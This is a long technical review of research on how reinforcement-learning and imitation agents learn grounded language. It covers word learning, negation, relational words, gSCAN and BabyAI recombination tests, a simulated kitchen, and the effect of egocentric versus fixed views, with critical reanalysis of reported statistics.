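The most surprising result is in the bottom row. León and colleagues left this agent's convolutional layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest, and it still followed new instructions in most cases. A short companion piece, *Agent, do you see it now?*, concludes that a vision network suited to the environment may matter more than a generic one trained in it. Random kernels can be enough if every copy of an object produces the same numbers, because later layers can then learn what those numbers stand for.

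This result has limits. An agent with picture instructions can succeed by matching one tile to another, which is easier than learning a word. Results often varied widely across the five runs. The researchers also used a separate set of held-out objects to decide which version of each agent to keep, which favours versions that generalize. A 3D room has no tiles to align with. The table also shows that more variety can make up for poor alignment, since the unaligned residual network handled "not X" as well as the aligned one with 20 objects instead of six.

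### When reward is not enough

All of this assumes that the agent learns something in the first place. The agents of Hermann and colleagues did not when they had only the reward to learn from. In a room with two objects and a vocabulary of 59 words, they showed no improvement after millions of episodes. The researchers therefore added auxiliary objectives, extra prediction tasks that train the same network and provide a learning signal even when there is no reward:

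- Temporal autoencoding: predict the next image from the present one and the chosen action.
- Language prediction: predict the words of the instruction from the image.
- Reward prediction: predict the reward from recent observations.
- Value replay: train the critic again on stored experience.

The agent with all four learned fastest. Language prediction is most directly connected to binding, because the vision network has to carry information about stripes to predict "striped" from an image. It can learn this at every time step instead of once per episode.

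But auxiliary objectives are not always necessary. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained a simple concatenating agent on 56 single words in the same simulator, and it learned them from reward alone. Adding reward prediction only sped up learning. For this objective, the network takes the instruction and the last four observations of a stored episode and predicts whether the reward was positive, negative or zero, so it learns whether a word fits a view without having to move. The two papers share three authors and use similar rooms, so the difference in results probably comes from details such as the time limit or the layers that process the language. Hermann's result shows only that reward alone can fail on a simple task.

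An auxiliary objective can also help when there are many instructions. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 1,024 recorded episodes in a grid with ten goal positions and varied the number of arbitrary codes that stood for those positions. The agent did well with fewer than 16 codes, but its success fell sharply as the number rose towards 512, which left only two episodes per code. Doubling the size of the network didn't solve the problem. Their method adds an objective that makes the encoding of an instruction similar to the encoding of an episode that carried it out and dissimilar to others. It also has the critic estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. On BabyAI tasks outside the training distribution, the two changes together raised success from 72.6% for a standard method to 81.7%, and from 27.6% to 49.1% on instructions to put one object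 next to another.

### Learning words faster with a larger vocabulary

Hermann and colleagues also measured how quickly agents learned 20 new shape words, such as "banana" and "zebra". Agents that already knew 20 other shape words learned fastest, followed by agents that knew only "ball" and "tv", and then untrained agents. The agents that knew two words could already move around and tell objects from walls, which explains much of their advantage over the untrained agents but does not obviously explain why knowing 20 words helped more than knowing two.

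Hermann and colleagues credit the larger vocabulary, and Hill, Clark and colleagues found the same effect in their simpler agent. But the vision network may instead have become better at distinguishing shapes in general because it had been trained on 20 of them, regardless of what it had learned about words. The amount of training may also have differed. Hermann and colleagues say in their main text that they stopped the earlier training when the agent reached an average reward of 9.5 out of 10, which probably takes longer with 20 words than with two, but in a figure caption they say that the number of steps was the same.

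The order of learning also matters. When Hill, Clark and colleagues started an agent on two words and expanded the list to five, ten and then 40 as it mastered each stage, it learned the 40 words sooner than an agent trained on all of them from the start.

They then looked at which parts of the vision network the agent used for each kind of word. They modified the agent to weight every location in every layer according to the instruction. The agent put more weight on the lowest layer for colour words and on higher layers for shape words. This fits how convolutional networks build shapes out of simpler patterns. The agent relied less on vision for direction words such as "left" than for other words.

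### Single concepts before combinations

If knowing some words helps an agent learn others, learning "red" and "cube" separately might also help it learn "red cube" later. Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, using a concatenating agent based on one of Hill's. The room contained four objects, each in one of five colours and one of five shapes. The agents trained on 20 colour-shape pairs and were tested on the other five. They earned 10 points for reaching the target, and lost 3 for bumping into a wrong object and 1 for bumping into a wall. An agent was considered to have learned the task once it averaged at least 9 points over 100 episodes.

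Agents that trained on pairs from the start took 67,400 episodes to reach this level on the training pairs and 94,800 on the held-out ones. Agents that had first learned to follow single words took 600 and 5,500 episodes. Lin and colleagues describe these as 100-fold and 20-fold speed-ups. But learning the single words had taken 168,000 episodes, so the total for the held-out pairs was about 173,500, nearly twice as many as without single-word training. Single words were harder to learn than pairs. With "black", the agent has to ignore shape and accept any black object, while "black cube" always refers to the same thing.

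Three-part instructions, which no agent had trained on, provide the stronger argument for learning concepts first. For "red sphere cylinder", the target was a red sphere and a red cylinder together. The table gives the average reward without further training. "Familiar" instructions overlap with the training pairs, and "unseen" ones do not.

| Training | Episodes (thousands) | One word, familiar | One word, unseen | Three parts, familiar | Three parts, unseen |
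|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −24.4 | −23.4 | −29.2 | −36.5 |
| Pairs | 67.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | −5.1 |
| Pairs, for longer | 168.6 | −8.0 | −2.1 | −8.3 | −23.2 |
| Single words | 168 | | | 1.2 | −4.0 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168 + 0.6 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The agents that learned single words and then pairs did best by a wide margin. Extra training doesn't explain this, because agents trained on pairs alone for just as long did worse than those that stopped earlier. Lin and colleagues also found that the two-stage agents' memory used more dimensions to encode the three-part instructions. Seven dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with three in agents trained only on pairs. They suggest that the extra dimensions make complex combinations easier to represent.

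However, a reward of 5.5 is hard to interpret without knowing whether bumping into a wrong object ends the episode. If it does, then ignoring wall collisions, the agent chose correctly about 65% of the time, far better than the 25% expected from guessing. If the episode continues, an agent that ignored the instruction and visited the four objects in random order would hit 1.5 wrong ones on average before the target, for an average reward of 10 − 3 × 1.5 = 5.5. In that case, the two-stage agents might only have learned to search efficiently, without using the instruction. The results on pairs don't have this problem, because an agent searching this way could never average 9.

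In Hermann's experiments, by contrast, agents that trained only on word pairs began to generalize after fewer episodes than agents that also trained on single words. Hermann et al. suggest that a pair conveys more information per episode. The studies are compatible if training on single words takes more episodes but teaches the agent something more reusable, though only Lin's three-part test addresses reusability.

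How the words are encoded also affects how quickly agents learn. Lin's agents needed 94,800 episodes to master the held-out pairs when each word was an arbitrary code. They needed 72,600 with a frozen text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With BERT, which learned from text alone, they had not mastered the pairs after 200,000 episodes. CLIP's encodings already arranged the instructions by colour and shape, while BERT's overlapped.

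### Looking for the instruction inside the network

Researchers can also examine a trained network directly. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information, such as which object is the target, from the network's internal activity. Probes need controls, because some answers are easy to guess. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which studies agents trained by reward, scores a probe by

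(accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If m is 0.5, a probe that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6. A probe might also work out the answer for itself. To check for this, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of an agent in a box-pushing game, compares its probes with others that receive only the raw observation.

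A good probe score shows only that the information is present. To test whether the agent uses it, *When Does Reward Teach State?* changes the activity along the direction the probe found and checks whether the agent's action changes accordingly. It compares the result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, applied both kinds of test to robot models that often ignore their instructions. These models learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reward. Suppose that a robot sees a red cup and a green cup and has a habit of taking the green one. Ji and colleagues propose that the network marks the part of the image that the instruction refers to with a signal I, and the part that it favours from habit with a signal P. With r and g for the appearance of the two cups, the activity would be:

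| Instruction | At the red cup | At the green cup |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the red cup" | r + I | g + P |
| "Take the green cup" | r | g + P + I |

The researchers can isolate the instruction signal, I, by showing the network the same scene with two instructions. Subtracting the green cup's activity from the red cup's gives r − g − P + I under the first instruction and r − g − P − I under the second. Subtracting the second result from the first and halving gives I.

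They then strengthened I at the named object without retraining the model. On a set of picking tasks where the instruction conflicted with the habit, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the habit signal to the named object instead raised success to 50.8%. The instruction had already been influencing the robot, but too weakly to overcome the habit.

Training can also strengthen the instruction signal. Ji and colleagues added an auxiliary objective that rewards the network when a linear probe can easily find the named object. This objective requires images with the objects marked, but no new demonstrations. One model's success rate on the full set of tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Its instruction signal grew but kept roughly the same direction, and its habit signal changed little.

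An agent can develop a habit like this when the scene alone usually predicts the right action, as it does in many collections of robot demonstrations. In the red ball task, the agent also needs the instruction to choose the right action reliably, so training should strengthen the instruction's influence from the start.

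## New verbs, negation, relations and longer instructions

To follow "find a red hat", an agent only has to go to the right object, but a new verb changes what it has to do there. Hill and colleagues tested verbs in a 3D room where the agent could grip, move and rotate objects.

### Lifting and putting

In the lifting experiment, the agent learned by reward to find 43 objects and to lift 31 of them. It then had to lift the other 12 when instructed, without further training. Each trial used a small room with two objects, as in the red ball task. To find an object, the agent had to come within two metres of it and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To lift an object, the agent had to raise it above half a metre and hold it there for two seconds.

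The agent lifted the held-out objects with near-perfect accuracy. If it had treated "lift" as "find", it would have failed by looking at the helicopter without lifting it, and if it had understood "lift" but not "helicopter", it would have picked up the wrong object half the time. The held-out objects also differed in kind, since eight of the 12 were vehicles, while the 31 that the agent had learned to lift were things like mugs, pencils and balls.

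In a second version, the agent lifted all 43 objects in training, but only when the instruction named a colour, such as "lift a green object". It learned the objects' names from "find" instructions. It again did almost perfectly when told to lift a held-out object by name.

The putting experiment added a bed, a tray and three smaller objects. The agent learned to lift 28 objects and to put 18 of them on the bed or the tray, and was then tested on putting the other ten there. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with one time in six for choosing an object and a surface at random. Variety in training probably helped, since agents that had practised putting only three objects scored 63% in a simpler version of the task.

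Hill and colleagues caution that, in this simulator, the movements needed to lift an object barely depend on its shape. A white box appears around any object within reach, and the same grip action works on all of them. Shape matters somewhat more for putting, because an obstacle can knock an object out of the agent's grip. The agent therefore learned to apply a familiar routine to an object it knew by name, without having to work out how to pick up an awkwardly shaped one.

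Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, distinguish inductive generalization, which means giving a familiar response to a new combination of inputs, from productive generalization, which means producing a new combination of outputs. Lifting a helicopter is mostly inductive, because the instruction combines words in a new way but requires no new combination of movements.

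### Negation

Negation also needs no new movements, but it was much harder. Hill and colleagues put two different objects in the room and gave instructions such as "find a box" or "find not a box". For the negated instruction, one object was a box and the agent was rewarded for finding the other. The agent learned positive instructions for every object but negated instructions for only some of them. It was then tested on negated instructions for eight objects that it had only learned to find, including a teddy, a cushion and a toilet roll.

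| Negated words in training | Accuracy on trained negations | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With two objects, an agent that guessed would score 0.50. An agent that ignored "not" would always go to the named object and score 0. A score of 0.40 therefore means the agent went to the named object more often than to the correct one. For example, it would score 0.40 if it ignored "not" in a fifth of the trials and guessed in the rest. Hill and colleagues report no spread for these scores, so it is hard to say how reliably 0.40 differs from guessing.

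An agent can handle "red hat" by adding a score for redness to a score for being a hat, but it can't handle "not" this way. Suppose a room contains a teddy and a cushion. The agent must score the teddy higher for "find a teddy", so for "find not a teddy" the word "not" must add enough to the cushion's score to overcome that preference. For "find not a cushion", "not" must favour the teddy instead. A fixed bonus can't do both, so "not" has to interact with the noun and reverse whatever preference the noun creates.

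With only six negated words, a network can learn the reversal separately for each one. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent did something like this, learning "not a book" as a name for the other objects with negated training (the basketball, bottle, candle, comb and cuboid block). This would explain why it didn't learn a general rule, but not why it scored below chance. If such a name covered neither the teddy nor the cushion, the agent would have to guess, and if it covered the correct object, the agent would do better than guessing. Something must also have drawn it to the teddy, probably its training on "find a teddy", since it had only ever earned a reward for going to the teddy when it read the word "teddy".

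The improvement from 0.40 to 0.78 suggests that more negated words push the network towards a general rule. But the three training sets differ in other ways:

- The set of 100 is not an extension of the set of 40. The two lists share only nine names, and the longer one consists largely of furniture and household items.
- Two objects in the set of 100, a pillow and toilet tissue, closely resemble the cushion and toilet roll in the test. The smaller sets have a close match too, a cuboid block for the test's cube block.
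- The agent also learned more positive instructions, which gave its vision network more objects to practise on.
- The eight test words made up more than half of all the object names in the smallest experiment and about 7% in the largest. A noun that never appeared with "not" was therefore normal in the first case and rare in the last.

A cleaner experiment would add words to a single list and hold constant the share of nouns that never appear in negated instructions during training. Still, text-only work supports the general finding. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) varied how many different items of the same grammatical type appeared in a network's training data. Greater variety raised accuracy from around 2% to above 90% on a test with new sentence structures.

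Designers can also build the logic into the agent. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the BabyAI grid world with 162 tasks that use "and", "or" and "not". The agent first learns value functions, which estimate future reward, for simpler goals and then combines them. Because the network doesn't have to learn what "not" does, this method avoids the problem in Hill's experiment.

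### Larger, smaller, lighter, darker

Words such as "larger" describe an object relative to others, so the same mug can be the larger object in one room and the smaller in the next. Hermann and colleagues gave their agent a one-word instruction, "larger" or "smaller", and two objects of the same shape but different sizes. The agent trained on ten shapes, including balls, chairs and guitars, and was almost perfect on five new ones, including ladders and toothbrushes.

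For "lighter" and "darker", the two objects had the same colour in different shades. The agent trained on seven colours and did significantly better than chance on four new ones (red, magenta, grey and purple), but made mistakes. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a few colours are not enough to learn what people mean by "lighter" from the red, green and blue values of pixels. One general rule is to add up the three values, but a network could also learn narrower rules that work for the seven training colours. Size may be easier because the larger object usually fills more of the image, whatever its shape.

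These experiments test whether the agent can apply a word to new objects, not whether it can combine words in new ways. The agent could not have succeeded by memorizing which objects count as large, but it never had to work out the meaning of a phrase like "the larger red ladder" from its individual words.

Hermann and colleagues also trained an agent on relations between objects, such as "pick the red object next to the green object". Swapping "red" and "green" changes the target, so the agent had to use the order of the words. It learned this alongside two other tasks, but only when it started in a single room before moving to two rooms and a corridor. This shows that reward combined with auxiliary prediction tasks can teach an agent to use word order. The experiment did not hold out combinations of colours.

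### Where recombination fails in gSCAN

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, the source of the "yellow square" test. The benchmark covers many kinds of recombination using the same world and vocabulary. Its commands include "push the small red square cautiously", and its objects come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes. The agent can walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right. The network learns by imitation from more than 300,000 demonstrations.

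The table gives the percentage of test commands for which a network produced the entire sequence correctly. The 2020 network, which reads the command with an LSTM, is the main one that Ruis and colleagues tested. The other columns come from later work by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, 2021) and by Spilsbury and colleagues.

| Test | What is new | LSTM, 2020 | Transformer, 2021 | Generated examples, 2023 |
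|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (random test set) | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| B | Calling a yellow square "yellow square" | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| C | A red square as the target | 24 | 99 | 98 |
| D | A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35 | 99 | 99 |
| F | Pushing a square of size 3 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| G | "Cautiously", after one example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 | 80 |
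| I | Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2 | | |

The LSTM's one clear success on a new combination, test F, resembles Hill's lifting result. Heavy objects need two pushes to move one cell. The network had never pushed a square of size 3, but it had pulled one and had pushed other heavy objects. In the test, it correctly pushed twice.

Some of its other scores are less impressive than they look. In test C, as in ReaSCAN's version, red squares had appeared in training only in the background. When the command said only "red square", the network succeeded 8% of the time, about half the rate it would have achieved by walking correctly to a random object. As with Hill's negated words, training seems to have taught it a preference that was wrong for the test. In test E, the network did best when the command also named the circle's colour, succeeding 53% of the time. That is about what an agent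 would score by picking at random between the two circles of that colour, so the network's 35% overall score is not evidence that it partly understood "small".

Ruis and colleagues also added artificial training examples, made by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. This raised the score on red squares to 79%, since the method can turn "red circle" into "red square". It didn't help with directions or adverbs, where words can't be swapped this way.

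Test I separately measured generalization to longer action sequences. The network trained on sequences of up to 15 actions and scored 95% on new examples of those lengths. Ruis and colleagues found that its score fell to 19% on sequences of 16 actions, 2% on sequences of 17 and less than 1% beyond 18.

### Finding the target and carrying out the action

Qiu and colleagues came close to solving five of the tests with a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate parts of its input to each other. Their design uses attention in both directions between the words and the grid. When they removed this attention between words and grid, the score fell to about 31% on yellow squares, 32% on red squares and 43% on "small". *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) also found that simple transformers with minor changes do well on gSCAN and its extensions.

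The tests that Qiu's network failed have little to do with identifying the object. On "cautiously", it ended in the correct cell 98% of the time but never produced the right sequence. On "pull while spinning", which requires four left turns before each move, it ended in the correct cell 88% of the time but produced the right sequence only 22% of the time. The network had seen "push" with "while spinning" and "pull" with other adverbs, but it usually failed to combine "pull" with "while spinning".

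The south-west test shows the same gap between locating a target and acting on it. In training, the network had walked south and west, but never both in one route. The LSTM attended to the correct cell but typically walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. A specialized design in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) scored about 12% on this test.

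Spilsbury and colleagues improved performance on "while spinning" commands by giving a transformer worked examples for each test command. One network generates similar commands for the same grid, such as "push" with "while spinning" or "pull" on its own, and another produces the actions for them. The transformer reads up to 16 of these examples before responding to the test command. During training, the researchers repeatedly reassigned the action labels, so that "walk" might stand for "turn right", and the network had to rely on the examples. This raised the score on "pull while spinning" from 22% to 80%. The score fell to 21% when the examples containing the right verb were removed.

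The method did not solve the south-west or "cautiously" tests. To explain this, Spilsbury and colleagues looked for the required action patterns in the training data. If the labels are ignored, many training sequences have the same pattern as pulling while spinning, but only 6% match the south-west route and 0.0001% match "cautiously". The network could therefore reuse a familiar pattern with different actions, but was much worse at producing a rare one.

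Relations between objects are harder still. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "walk to a blue square north of a red circle", with another blue square elsewhere. Their network scored 59% when the relation "north" was new and 50% when "south-west" was new, although it had learned the neighbouring directions. Removing the network's two-way attention raised these scores to 86% and 87%, but lowered the score on yellow squares in the same set of tasks from 50% to 11%. A plain transformer that Spilsbury and colleagues trained later scored 82% and 81% on the new relations and 100% on yellow squares, so the trade-off came from the earlier networks rather than the task.

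Near-perfect gSCAN scores show less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues point out that the original commands can be understood without word order, since "square red the push" could only mean one thing. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) argues that gSCAN and ReaSCAN mostly test whether a network can find the target, because the route usually follows from the grid. That is a fair description of the task for a person, but the south-west results show that a network can find the target and still get the route wrong.

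These failures may not carry over to agents trained by reward. A gSCAN network receives the grid once and has to output the whole action sequence, and one wrong action counts as failure. Hill's agent receives a new image after every action, so if it has walked too far west, it can see that the target is now to the south. Ruis and colleagues expected a reinforcement learning version of gSCAN to be harder. Learning from reward probably would make it harder, but the chance to correct mistakes should make at least the south-west test easier.

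### Longer instructions learned by reward

BabyAI gives some evidence about this because its agents observe the world at every step. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues trained their agents by reward and measured success rates on held-out instructions. Their results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. In the first four tasks, they held out the same six colour-object pairs, such as "red box".

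| Task | CNN-GRU | Cross-attention | ICMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, go to or open one thing | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Go to several objects in order | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object in a named location | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Put one object next to another | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Open doors in a new order | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pick up, go to, open or put next to | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

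Even the ordinary CNN-GRU network handled instructions with several steps, visiting objects in sequence and opening doors in new orders almost perfectly. But these instructions were no longer than the ones in training, so they don't test generalization to longer instructions, where the gSCAN network failed.

The CNN-GRU did worst on the two tasks that mix verbs. In the last task, the researchers withheld particular phrases, such as "go to the red box", but the agent could still learn about red boxes through other verbs. Of the six tasks, this one is the closest to Hill's lifting test, and it was also the hardest for ICMO. The CNN-GRU did poorly on it partly because it had not mastered the training instructions. It had mostly learned those for the first task, where its average return was 0.88 in training and 0.43 in the test.

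BabyAI results are hard to compare across papers because the environment has no standard set of held-out combinations. *FOSSIL* (2025), which trains BabyAI agents by imitation, says that earlier researchers had to generate many tasks and filter them by the target's properties. It introduces BabyAI-XGen, a version that lets researchers specify these properties directly.

### New tasks in a simulated kitchen

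In *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023) used human-written instructions, such as "Move the knife near the table and slice the apple". Their agent worked in a realistic simulated kitchen and learned from rewards, without demonstrations. It had to pick up an object, place one object in another, or slice food with a knife.

The agent handles a task as a series of subgoals, each of which is to go to an object and interact with it. It receives a reward for every correct interaction, so it can count the subgoals it has completed. It uses this count to decide which words to attend to. After picking up the knife, for example, it can shift its attention to "slice the apple".

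It then estimates the future reward for each possible action. An interaction consists of a verb b, such as slice, and an object o, such as a lettuce. An ordinary network estimates a separate value for every pair. Logeswaran and colleagues instead add two scores:

Q(s, b, o) = f₁(b | image, subgoal, nearby object) + f₂(o | subgoal)

Here, s is the current situation, f₁ scores the verb and f₂ scores the object. Suppose the current subgoal is to slice the lettuce, and f₁ gives 2 to slicing and 1 to picking up, while f₂ gives 3 to the lettuce and 0 to the apple. Slicing the lettuce then gets the highest total, 5, even if the agent has never done it. The agent could have learned the score for slicing from slicing apples and the score for the lettuce from picking lettuces up. If it had instead learned a separate value for each verb-object pair, this training would never have raised the value of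 slicing a lettuce.

The researchers tested two kinds of new task. The first kind combined two objects that the agent had encountered in the same type of task but never together, such as placing a potato on a plate. The second used an object that was new to that type of task, such as slicing a lettuce. The table gives success rates on descriptions that were new to the agent.

| Agent | Familiar tasks | New pair of objects | New verb for an object |
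|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text encoder | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gated attention | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Subgoals, separate values | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Subgoals, added scores | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Adding the scores made almost no difference on familiar tasks but raised success from 0.44 to 0.94 on new pairs and from 0.34 to 0.91 on new verbs. Attention to subgoals was therefore not enough for generalization unless the agent also scored actions in a way that matched the structure of the instructions.

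The kitchen environment was simpler than it looked, because a perfect object recognizer identified everything in view and all the tasks took place in one kitchen. During the test, the agent also needed the environment to supply the count of completed subgoals, which in effect signaled when to move on to the next part of the instruction. The new-verb test had only five tasks, which involved slicing a lettuce or placing a knife somewhere.

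Hill's agent managed a similar recombination without adding scores in this way. One reason may be that its grip action works on any object within reach, so lifting a helicopter doesn't require a separate output that might have gone untrained. The agent had also practised lifting 31 objects, while the kitchen agent had practised slicing only four foods.

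## First-person view, 3D worlds and movement

Hill and colleagues note that the improvement in their negation experiment is not surprising in itself, because neural networks usually generalize better with more training data. They therefore also tested whether the kind of experience matters when the number of words and objects stays the same, using matching tasks in a flat grid and a 3D room. They then varied the agent's view and whether it could move.

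### A flat grid and a 3D room

In the grid, the agent always sees the entire room of 9 × 9 cells from above, including itself as a white square. Its four actions move it one cell up, down, left or right. In 3D, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and the image changes whenever it moves or turns.

On the colour-shape test, the agents averaged 0.97 in 3D and 0.91 in the grid, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.08. Hill and colleagues compared the groups with a t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by an estimate of how much that gap would vary by chance:

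t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n is the number of agents in each group. With five agents per group, t has to exceed about 2.31 to be significant at the usual 5% level, but it was 1.38 (p = 0.20). With scores spread this widely, the gap had to be about ten points to reach significance, but the grid agents scored 0.91, so the other group could score at most nine points higher. The task was so easy for the grid agents that the comparison could not reveal much. The two worlds also used different shapes.

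The agent's results in the two worlds differed more clearly on a harder task. Hill and colleagues reduced the putting task to ten objects and one bed so it would work in both worlds. The agent learned to find all ten objects by name, but practised carrying only three of them to the bed. The test was to carry the other seven. In the grid, the agent picks up an object by walking onto its cell, and the object then covers the agent in the image. Walking onto the bed ends the episode, with a reward if the agent has brought the right object.

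The 3D and grid agents both scored 0.99 in training. In the test, the 3D agents scored 0.63 and the grid agents 0.40 (t = 3.48). Hill and colleagues report p < 0.005, which looks like a one-sided value. The two-sided value is about 0.008, still significant. When the grid agents failed, they either brought the wrong object or ran out of time.

Neither group had mastered the task. If the room held three small objects, as in the original putting task, choosing at random would score 0.33. An agent that identified the right object in 10% of trials and chose at random in the rest would score 0.40, and one that identified it in 45% would score 0.63.

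### Centring the image on the agent

The grid and the 3D room differ in their physics, their actions and the number of images an agent sees, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Hill and colleagues therefore changed only the view in the grid, replacing the fixed image of the whole room with an egocentric view, a window of 5 × 5 cells with the agent always in the middle. The training task was harder for the agents, but they did better in the test. The table includes two further control experiments, with the standard deviation after each test score.

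| Putting task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, fixed view, agent visible behind its load | | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Grid, centred view of 5 × 5 cells | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, centred view of the whole room | | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

Centring the view on the agent closed 20 points of the 23-point gap between the grid and the 3D room. But the small window also hides part of the room, so an agent in one corner can't see a bed in the opposite corner. Having to remember where things are might have made the agent's behaviour more robust.

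To test this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred window until it always showed the whole room. The window has to be about twice as wide as the room, because the agent may be in a corner. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020), which uses the same kind of padding, notes that this seems counterproductive at first because the larger image needs many more weights. Hill's agents still scored 0.64 with this larger window, so the benefit had not come from hiding part of the room.

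Hill and colleagues had to shrink each cell from 9 × 9 pixels to 7 × 7 because the image was larger. As a check, they trained fixed-view agents at this resolution, but they did not report the agents' score. The smaller cells probably did not cause the improvement, because Hill's network is weakly aligned with 9-pixel cells by León and colleagues' measure but would not be aligned with 7-pixel ones.

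The other control deals with the fact that an object covers the agent when the agent carries it. With a fixed view, the agent could be under any of the objects on the screen and has to remember which one, whereas with a centred view it is always in the middle. Hill and colleagues made the white square visible behind the object, which should have removed this difficulty, but the fixed-view agents did no better.

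This control doesn't entirely rule out that the agents had trouble locating themselves. A white square behind a toy looks different from a white square behind a cup, and the agents had practised carrying only three objects to the bed. Hill and colleagues suggest that three examples may be too few for an agent to learn to tell itself apart from the object it is carrying.

### Why a fixed place in the image could help

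Suppose that the agent and the bed both move one cell to the right. The agent should still take the same action, because the bed is in the same direction and at the same distance. If T is this shift, s is the original situation and O is the function that turns a situation into an image, then in a centred view

O(T(s)) = O(s), so π(O(T(s))) = π(O(s))

apart from the position of the walls. The policy π receives the same image and has to respond in the same way. In a fixed view, the two images differ, and the network has to learn from experience that they call for the same action. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, illustrate the idea with a robot hand and a cube that move together across a table.

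Centring the view on the agent considerably reduces the number of distinct arrangements, even in a small room. In a 9 × 9 room, there are 81 × 80 = 6,480 ways to place an agent and a bed in different cells. In a centred view that shows the whole room, the bed can appear in only 17 × 17 − 1 = 288 positions relative to the agent.

This could matter most when the agent carries an unfamiliar object. With a centred view, a rule such as "if the bed is to the right of the centre, go right" works whatever the agent is carrying. With a fixed view, the network has to compare the bed's position with the agent's, and in the putting trials it had learned to do this while one of three objects covered the agent. A fourth object could disrupt the comparison even if the agent knew the object's name. This explanation fits the scores, but Hill and colleagues did not test it by examining the network's internal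 activity. They also say their work does not explain why their agents generalize.

The actions also have to suit the view. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) compared egocentric and fixed views in a task where the agent had to learn whether a dominant agent could see a piece of food. In reinforcement learning, agents with an egocentric view learned faster and performed better. Actions such as "move forward" required only the food's position relative to the agent, while actions tied to fixed directions also required the agent's heading, which the egocentric image did not show directly. When networks instead learned from correct answers about what the dominant agent could see, the fixed view worked best. An egocentric view may therefore be better for choosing movements but not for every judgement about a scene.

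Hill's grid avoided the mismatch because its centred view scrolled but did not rotate, so "up" always meant the same direction in the image.

### How secure the viewpoint result is

The improvement from the fixed view to the small centred window was only just significant, with t = 2.35 against a threshold of 2.31. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 40 points. The appendix gives the fixed-view score as 0.42 instead of 0.40. With that score and the published standard deviations, t would be about 2.0, below the threshold.

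The window that showed the whole room provides better evidence. Its five agents had similar scores, and comparing them with the fixed-view agents gives a t of about 3.7, or 3.4 with the higher fixed-view score. However, the two conditions also differed in resolution, and, as in the colour-shape test, all five agents in each condition faced the same test items.

The results also come from one laboratory and one network design. León and colleagues found that training length can change the result for this kind of network. When they trained it on negation with 20 objects and used a separate set of objects to decide when to stop, it followed new negated instructions correctly. Without early stopping, it did the opposite of what it was told. León and colleagues attribute this failure to the kind of overfitting that Hill and colleagues suspected in their own negation experiment.

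Overfitting of this kind could also have affected the putting task. Hill's fixed-view agents reached 0.99 in training, while the small-window agents reached only 0.93, so the fixed-view agents may have adapted more closely to the three training objects. Stopping both groups at the same training score would test this.

The number of training objects seems to matter at least as much as the view. The 3D score was 0.63 with three training objects, compared with over 0.90 in the original putting task, which had 18. That difference is larger than the one between the fixed and centred views, although the 18-object experiment also added a tray and changed which objects the agent learned about. A first-person view in a 3D room was not enough for reliable generalization with only three training objects.

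*Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025) reports similar results with Hill's architecture, adapted for a first-person 3D room with four possible targets. The instructions used words for quantity and distance, such as "few yellow cubes" and "those green cylinders", or for position, such as "green cube above blue cylinder". The agents trained on 80% of the possible instructions until they succeeded in 80% of episodes. With the remaining instructions, which were new combinations, they succeeded in 76% to 79% of episodes.

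But agents that started with all eight position words at once never learned the task, even after 3.5 million episodes, and scored 24.8% in the test, the same as guessing. Agents that began with two or four of the words and added the rest later scored about 76%. All these agents had the same first-person view, so the difference came from the order of training. Lin, Kumar and Tan did not build a flat version of the room, so their results can't show whether the first-person view helped.

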